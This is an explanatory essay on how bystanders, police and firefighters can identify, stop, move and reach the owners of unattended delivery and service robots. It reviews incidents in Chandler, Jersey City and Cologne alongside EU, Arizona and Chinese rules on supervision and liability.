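When a robot cannot reach its operator, someone nearby may have to stop it. On 15 June 2026, a DoorDash delivery robot named Dot, carrying a customer's food, drove towards police in Chandler, Arizona, who had surrounded a house while investigating a possible weapons offence. Officers told it to turn round, but it did not respond and kept moving towards the police perimeter, according to *Food Delivery Robot Caught in the Middle of Arizona SWAT Situation*, an article on a police news site.

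No operator was at the scene, so police contacted DoorDash, as Geo News (2026) reports, and a technician took the robot away in a box truck. *Scenă ireală în SUA*, in the Romanian newspaper Libertatea, adds that the officers gave up on moving the robot themselves and that an employee steered it to the truck's ramp after the operation ended. The other accounts mention neither detail. Dot weighs 350 pounds (about 160 kg), according to Fortune (2025), so officers watching a suspect could hardly have carried it away.

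In a statement quoted by the legal writer Natalie Moritz, DoorDash said the robot "behaved as designed" by stopping and waiting safely. This fits the police account if the robot drove up to the perimeter, failed to respond to the order and only then stopped, but in that case the defence covers only the end of the episode. DoorDash also said it was still reviewing the incident, so its verdict on the design was premature. According to DoorDash's *Meet Dot*, remote operators and a local team can step in. None of the accounts explains when those staff noticed the police, or why they did not turn the robot round before it reached the perimeter.

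### Telling whether a robot is on and supervised

Companies that run driverless vehicles write guides for police, fire and ambulance crews. Robomart's *Emergency Response Guide & Law Enforcement Interaction Plan* (2025), one of the clearer ones, covers a delivery vehicle called the RM5. Blue lights come on when the RM5 is in autonomous mode. On the test cars that Zoox (2025) describes, an officer has to look for a letter A on a display.

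Both signals indicate the driving mode, but neither shows whether anyone is supervising. An RM5 whose remote staff had all left would presumably show the same blue lights as one with an employee watching it constantly. An unlit lamp doesn't show this either, because the vehicle might be off or in standby, or the bulb might have failed.

The path robot could give strangers more information. A lamp wired to the motors' power supply would light whenever the wheels could turn, whatever the software was doing. A small display could count down the minutes left on the operator's permission. A passer-by who read "9 minutes" would know that somebody had renewed the permission recently, and that the robot could run for about nine more minutes unless somebody renewed it again.

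A person walking beside a robot may not be controlling it either. In October 2026, police in Cologne seized a humanoid robot after it allegedly groped a 16-year-old girl while two young men accompanied it. Police could not immediately establish who was controlling it. ABC News' *Police confiscate robot that groped 16-year-old girl* (2026) reports that investigators were examining whether somebody had programmed the movements in advance or was controlling them live. Videos show one of the men shouting at the robot and pulling it backward, which fits either possibility. Police treated both men as suspects but had not charged them.

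### Finding the owner

Each RM5 has a call sign printed below a hatch on its side, and a code that any smartphone camera can scan. The code opens a page with the vehicle's insurance, registration and permits, and links for contacting the company. Zoox keeps similar papers in the centre console of its test cars, where only someone who can get inside can read them. A Tesla's identification number is visible through the windscreen, according to Tesla's *Robotaxi First Responder Interaction Plan*.

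A phone number in large digits works better than a scannable code. The stranger's phone needs a signal to open the code's page, and a robot that has lost contact with its operator may have stopped where phones have no signal either. The stranger can write the number down, walk to where there is a signal, and call.

Small businesses often label a robot with the operator's own mobile number. If the path robot's operator is in hospital, nobody may answer. The robot should therefore also carry the number of a second person who can come and turn it off.

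### Halting it

Talking to the robot did not work in Chandler. Standing in front of a robot usually stops it, but only temporarily. Omron's LD-250, an indoor cart, stops when its laser detects an object too close to it and resumes after a two-second delay, according to ManualsLib's *2.2 What to Do in an Emergency*. A bystander who blocks it therefore has to stay there. Pressing either of its two red buttons keeps it stopped, because the button locks down. Omron put one button on each side so that nobody has to walk round the front to reach it.

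Battalion Chief Richard Gorman describes, in 1st Responder News' *Automated Delivery Robot disrupts Jersey City Fireground Activity*, a delivery robot that had no obvious way out of his crew's work area in Jersey City, New Jersey. The firefighters were lowering a 35-foot ladder near electrical lines when one of them noticed the robot at ground level. They had strung warning tape at chest height, above the robot's field of view. Everyone stopped work while it turned back and forth looking for a route. The firefighters eventually moved the ladder and a hose so it could drive on.

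A manager for the robot's operator, Avride, told the fire department that the robot would have recognised a traffic cone and stayed out. This is the company's assurance rather than a test result, but cones are cheap and most fire engines carry some. Gorman also found remote help slow, because staff try to work out how the robot got into trouble before they move it. His checklist for other crews includes making a barrier or a stop gesture, immobilising the robot if necessary, and checking the battery for hazards. It has no instructions for immobilising the robot, which would be hard to give in a general checklist while every make has different controls.

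A stopped robot can still be in the way. Landymore, in *Two Delivery Bots Blunder Into the Middle of a Police Incident*, describes two pavement robots that came face to face beside police and firefighters helping a man in apparent distress. Neither robot seemed able to decide whether to proceed. A stranger in that situation needs the robots to leave, so a stop button would make matters worse unless someone could then push them aside.

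### Should anybody be able to press stop?

The RM5 has a bright red stop button near its front right corner. Robomart's guide reserves the button for authorised first responders and police to use in emergencies. So a passer-by who sees a child's coat caught in a wheel can reach the button, but is not one of the people Robomart wants to press it. The guide also asks readers not to distribute it publicly without permission, although the Texas Department of Public Safety has put it online.

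Companies have reasons to restrict strangers' ability to stop a robot. A stopped robot is easier to steal or rob than a moving one, and some people will press a stop button for fun. A prankster could also stop a robot on a road crossing or a railway line, where standing still is more dangerous than moving.

A visible stop button adds less to the risk of theft than it seems to, because a thief can already stop most robots by standing in front of them, and can pick up a small one. A locked compartment and a tracking device protect against theft better than hiding the button does. Pranksters can also stop a robot by blocking it, but it will usually drive on once they get bored. If they press a stop button that locks in place, the robot stays stopped until its owner comes.

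The cost of that wait depends on how the owner restarts the robot. Suppose strangers press the path robot's button as a prank twice a day. If somebody has to walk over each time, at the earlier figure of $3, the pranks cost about $2,200 a year. If the operator can check the video and resume from a phone, at $1.20, they cost about $900. At $900 a year, the button would pay for itself if it prevented one $9,000 injury every ten years. There appear to be no published figures on how often people misuse such buttons, so an owner would have to try one and count.

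That suggests two controls on the path robot:

- A large public button stops the wheels and brush at once and alerts the operator. The operator can resume from the phone, but only after looking at the live video and seeing that nobody is touching the robot. If the operator does not respond within two minutes, the robot cuts its drive power and stays off.
- A separate emergency stop cuts the power immediately and locks until somebody releases it by hand.

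The public button should stop the robot immediately, even on a crossing, because the person pressing it may have a foot under the wheel. Making the robot easy to push out of the way is safer than letting it clear the road before it stops.

### Moving it without making things worse

Brakes matter more than weight when people try to move a wheeled robot. Pushing a 160 kg robot on level ground takes about 30 newtons if its wheels turn freely, a force a child could manage. With the brakes locked on dry tarmac, it takes about 1,100 newtons, roughly the force needed to lift a 110 kg man. Both figures assume typical friction for rubber tyres. Spring-loaded brakes, which make a robot safe when its power fails, also make it hard for strangers to move it off a road.

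Robomart solves this with a hidden switch. A responder opens the charging cover behind the left rear wheel and holds the ignition switch for 20 seconds, which releases the brakes. The company warns that this also disables key safety systems, so responders should use it only on a disabled vehicle and secure the wheels first. The warning is sensible because the RM5 weighs 2,205 pounds, or one tonne, and on a 3% slope with its brakes off it could reach about 2 metres per second after rolling 10 metres.

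A lever that releases the brakes only while somebody holds it would suit the path robot better. Anyone could squeeze it and push the robot to the verge, and the brakes would come back on when they let go, so the robot would not be left free to roll.

Towing a robot vehicle also risks restarting it unexpectedly. Robomart tells police to turn off the low-voltage power, use a flatbed truck, and make sure nobody accidentally resets the vehicle and powers it on. Factories use padlocks to prevent the same kind of accidental restart.

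### Reaching somebody who can keep it off

A stranger who stops a robot still needs its owner to keep it from starting again. Serve's operations centres can pause, reroute or disable its robots at any hour, Diaz writes for the company in *Introducing Our First Responder Interaction Plan (FRIP)*. Those commands need a working link, so if a robot has lost contact, the centre has to send a person.

Whom responders should contact differs by company. Motional's *Robotaxi First Responder Interaction Plan* (2026) makes the first contact the company's staff, who sit in the front seat or follow in another car. Zoox's *Law Enforcement Interaction Plan* (2025) warns responders that passengers in its driverless cars are only riders and cannot speak for the company. Avride's *First Responder Interaction Plan* tells responders to call a hotline if a car's human operator is missing and give the number plate,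 the location and the reason. Staff then explain how to approach and move the car.

Fire crews should not have to learn a different procedure for each brand during an emergency. Publishing a phone number also doesn't guarantee help. San Francisco's dispatchers spent most of their calls to Waymo on hold during the 2025 blackout. 凤凰网 reported that when robotaxis stopped across Wuhan, the SOS buttons inside them brought passengers no effective help. A city that licenses robots could call each company's number at random times and publish how long staff take to answer.

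### The European rule on supervision

The European Union's Machinery Regulation, *Regulation (EU) 2023/1230* (2023), comes closest to a legal rule against leaving a robot running. It applies from 20 January 2027. The consolidated text of 29 May 2026 incorporates one amending regulation, which concerns goods needed in a crisis and does not change the supervision clause.

The regulation defines autonomous mobile machinery as a machine that can perform its essential safety functions within its working area without an operator's constant attention. Where relevant, such a machine must have a "supervisory function", a remote link through which a supervisor receives information and gives a few orders. Clause 3.2.4 of Annex III sets out how this link must work:

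- The supervisor must get a complete and accurate view of the machine's operation, movement and safe positioning.
- The link must alert the supervisor to dangerous or unforeseen situations that need intervention, including ones that are about to arise.
- The supervisor may only stop the machine, start it, or move it to a safe position and state.
- These orders may work only when the supervisor can see the machine's movement and working area, directly or indirectly, and its protective devices are operational.
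- If the supervisory function is not active, the machine must not be able to operate.

The last requirement is a form of default-off design, stricter than anything in the American rules on idling cars. But it requires only that the function be active, not that a person be watching. The regulation defines supervision as "non permanent", so the supervisor may look away. If the path robot's operator leaves a tablet in the van with the app open, the function is arguably active even though nobody is using it. A maker could close this gap by treating the function as active only while a person keeps answering checks, but the clause does not clearly require that.

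Read literally, the fourth requirement would prevent a supervisor whose video has failed from sending a stop order, because the supervisor must be able to see the machine to stop it as well as to start it. The rest of the clause probably limits the harm. Without video, the supervisor no longer has a complete view, so the function is arguably inactive and the machine should stop by itself. Its control system must in any case perform the safety functions without relying on the supervisor.

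The regulation also leaves unclear how far an automatic stop may involve movement. This matters for the path robot, which drives back along its route to a refuge after losing contact. A strict inspector might object that driving counts as operating. The maker could reply that getting out of the way is one of the safety functions the robot has to perform alone. That is the better reading for a robot on a road crossing, since the alternative leaves it in traffic.

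de Koning (2025), in *Safety and Highly Automated Machinery*, reads the clause as giving supervisors the job of stepping in when events require it. She studied off-road machines for a doctorate in Finland and concluded that the new rules may make a maker's work harder, because it remains unclear which standards a highly automated machine has to meet. She has proposed rating machines by how well they detect a hazard and how well they can respond to it themselves, judged against human reaction times. A rating of that kind would address the weakness of the clause, since an active link is of little use to someone who needs ten seconds to understand what it shows.

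Other clauses help a stranger more directly. An autonomous machine must either work inside a protected enclosure or detect people, domestic animals and other obstacles that could create a risk. The path has no enclosure, so the robot needs detectors, though they do not necessarily have to protect wild animals such as hedgehogs. The maker must mark the machine's mass on it, which helps someone deciding whether to push it. The chapter on mobile machinery does not require the machine to carry the owner's phone number or a stop button for the public. It does require makers to prevent unauthorised use of the controls where necessary, but this should still allow a public button that can stop the robot and never start it.

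The maker is answerable for all of this because the regulation governs how companies design and build machines for sale. It describes the supervisor's equipment in detail but does not require the supervisor to use it. Countries may add their own rules to protect people when others use the machines.

### The AI Act's stop requirement

Article 14 of the EU's AI Act also requires a company that supplies a high-risk AI system to design it so that people can oversee it, including by bringing it to a halt in a safe state with a "stop" button or a similar procedure. Under the Act, a business that uses the system must assign this oversight to people with the necessary competence and authority. The Act therefore goes further than the Machinery Regulation in one respect, because it places a duty on the business that runs the machine as well as on the maker.

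The EU AI Act is weaker than the Machinery Regulation in some respects. Article 14 of the Act gives the stop control to the people overseeing the system, but not to a stranger beside it. It also has no counterpart to the Machinery Regulation's rule that a machine must not operate while its supervisory function is inactive. Article 14 applies only to systems that the Act classes as high-risk, which may not include a leaf-clearing robot. The National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026) gives the current start dates for the high-risk duties as 2 December 2027 and 2 August 2028, both later than the Machinery Regulation's.

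### Arizona's law on delivery robots

American states have written laws specifically for delivery robots. Arizona calls them personal delivery devices and gives them the rights and responsibilities of pedestrians. According to Gorman, New Jersey's size and speed limits also make such a robot a pedestrian. *Doordash Dot and Polar Labs’ Personal Delivery Device*, from a cycling-law blog, treats Dot as a personal delivery device.

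Arizona Legislature's *28-1223. Operator* allows only a business to operate such a robot, and only if a human agent of the business can monitor or physically control it. An employee who could watch the robot drive into a police operation but could not stop it would therefore satisfy the law, as would one who could watch but was looking at something else. If the link fails and no employee is near, arguably nobody can do either, and the business has no right to keep the robot running. But the section does not require the robot to stop when that happens.

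Under FindLaw's *Arizona Revised Statutes Title 28. Transportation § 28-1223. Operator*, the business counts as the operator when somebody assesses whether the robot has obeyed the traffic laws. An employee who takes control outside the scope of the job, for instance to frighten a friend, becomes the operator. Ordering the food or dispatching the robot does not by itself make a person the operator.

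According to FindLaw, the robot must yield to other traffic and not unreasonably interfere with it. Arizona Legislature's *28-1225. Areas of operation; speed limits* allows 12 mph in pedestrian areas. A town that considers this unsafe may set a lower limit, but not below 7 mph, which is faster than most people can walk. A summary of the 2020 bill by the Arizona State Senate adds that towns may not limit the robots' hours or zones in a way that conflicts with state law. By that account, an Arizona town could not ban delivery robots at night, as some German cities do with robotic mowers. The summary also states that the bill does not affect police officers' authority to enforce the law, though this authority was not much use in Chandler because the robot could not take an order from an officer.

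The definition of the operator applies only to the traffic laws, so none of this decides who pays for an injury. The county's Superior Court may soon have to decide that in the pending case of the 73-year-old university parking attendant whom a Starship robot knocked over. KJZZ's *Lawsuit claims ASU employee was struck, injured by a food delivery robot* (2026) notes that the state requires operators to carry general liability insurance of up to $100,000. A serious injury to one person could cost more than that.

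### China's standard for automated cars

凤凰网 reports that drafters in China completed a mandatory national standard for automated cars on 16 June 2026 and submitted it for approval. Under the standard, when communication is unstable or remote assistance fails, the car's own system must respond reasonably and may not leave the problem to remote staff. The duty falls on whoever builds the driving system, and a company could not excuse a blocked road by blaming a failed network.

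The word "reasonable" is open to interpretation. The cars in Wuhan stopped in their lanes after reportedly losing contact, and a company might call that reasonable because it was the simplest way to avoid a collision. The standard would be more useful if inspectors tested it by cutting a car's connection on a busy ring road, or a closed copy of one, and recording whether the car left the traffic. The standard covers cars but not pavement robots, so one that lost contact in the same city could still wait in a doorway indefinitely.

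### Who would answer for the path robot

After an injury, a court would mostly apply ordinary rules on carelessness and defective products, which vary by country. The laws above would still matter, because breaking a safety rule is strong evidence against a company. Assuming that a maintenance firm owns the path robot and employs its operator, the likely answers are these:

| What happened | Who would probably answer | What that person or firm might argue |
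|---|---|---|
| The operator drove to the next job and forgot the robot, with the supervision app still running | The firm, as the operator's employer | The maker should not have let an unused app count as supervision |
| The link failed behind a hill and the robot kept sweeping | The maker | The firm turned off the time-out or used the robot outside its mapped area |
| The operator said "keep going" and never came back | The firm, perhaps with the maker | The robot accepted an order with no end |
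| A remote employee was watching 20 robots and missed the alert | The firm, for giving one person too many | The alert was unclear, which is the maker's fault |
| A passer-by released the brakes and the robot rolled into somebody | Unclear | The passer-by was trying to help, and the robot had no instructions on it |

The third case shows a gap in the European rules. A manufacturer has to specify where an autonomous machine is meant to travel and work, but nothing in the chapter on mobile machinery requires anyone to specify when the work must end. A firm can fill the gap by requiring every job to have a finishing time before its staff start it.

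Older machines are another gap. The Machinery Regulation applies to machines when companies put them on the market, so a robot bought in 2026 can still be working in 2030 without a supervisory function. The regulation also mostly excludes robotaxis, drones and seagoing survey boats, because other laws cover vehicles, aircraft and ships. Arizona's law helps even less with the path robot. If the operator left it running on a path in Phoenix, the requirement for a human capable of monitoring it would probably not apply, because the robot carries no deliveries.

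### Robots that belong to private people

The law has the widest gaps for a humanoid that an individual buys and takes into the street. Arizona lets only businesses operate delivery robots, so there is at least a business answerable for every legal one. The AI Act's duties for users don't apply to people acting in a personal, non-professional capacity. The Machinery Regulation still binds the maker, unless the maker can show that the robot is an excluded household appliance. That argument might be plausible for a humanoid sold to fold laundry, but much less so once the buyer walks it through a city centre.

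Such a robot need not have a number plate, a hotline or a guide for the police. In Cologne, officers found the robot in the boot of a vehicle, with people who could answer questions about it. If its owner had walked away and left it moving, they would have found nothing visible linking it to anyone and no published procedure for turning it off. The police spokesman told the Associated Press that the case was "new territory".

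Ordinary law can deal with an owner who uses a robot to hurt somebody, whether by remote control or by programming it beforehand. An owner who stops paying attention is harder to hold responsible, because investigators have to find that person and then show what they neglected to do. To make owners easier to find, a country could require any robot above a certain weight or speed to carry a registered number in public, as many already do for drones. It could also require these robots to have a stop control that works without the owner's phone. Owners of small, slow robots would object to the paperwork, with some reason, so the threshold should depend on how much harm a robot can do unattended.
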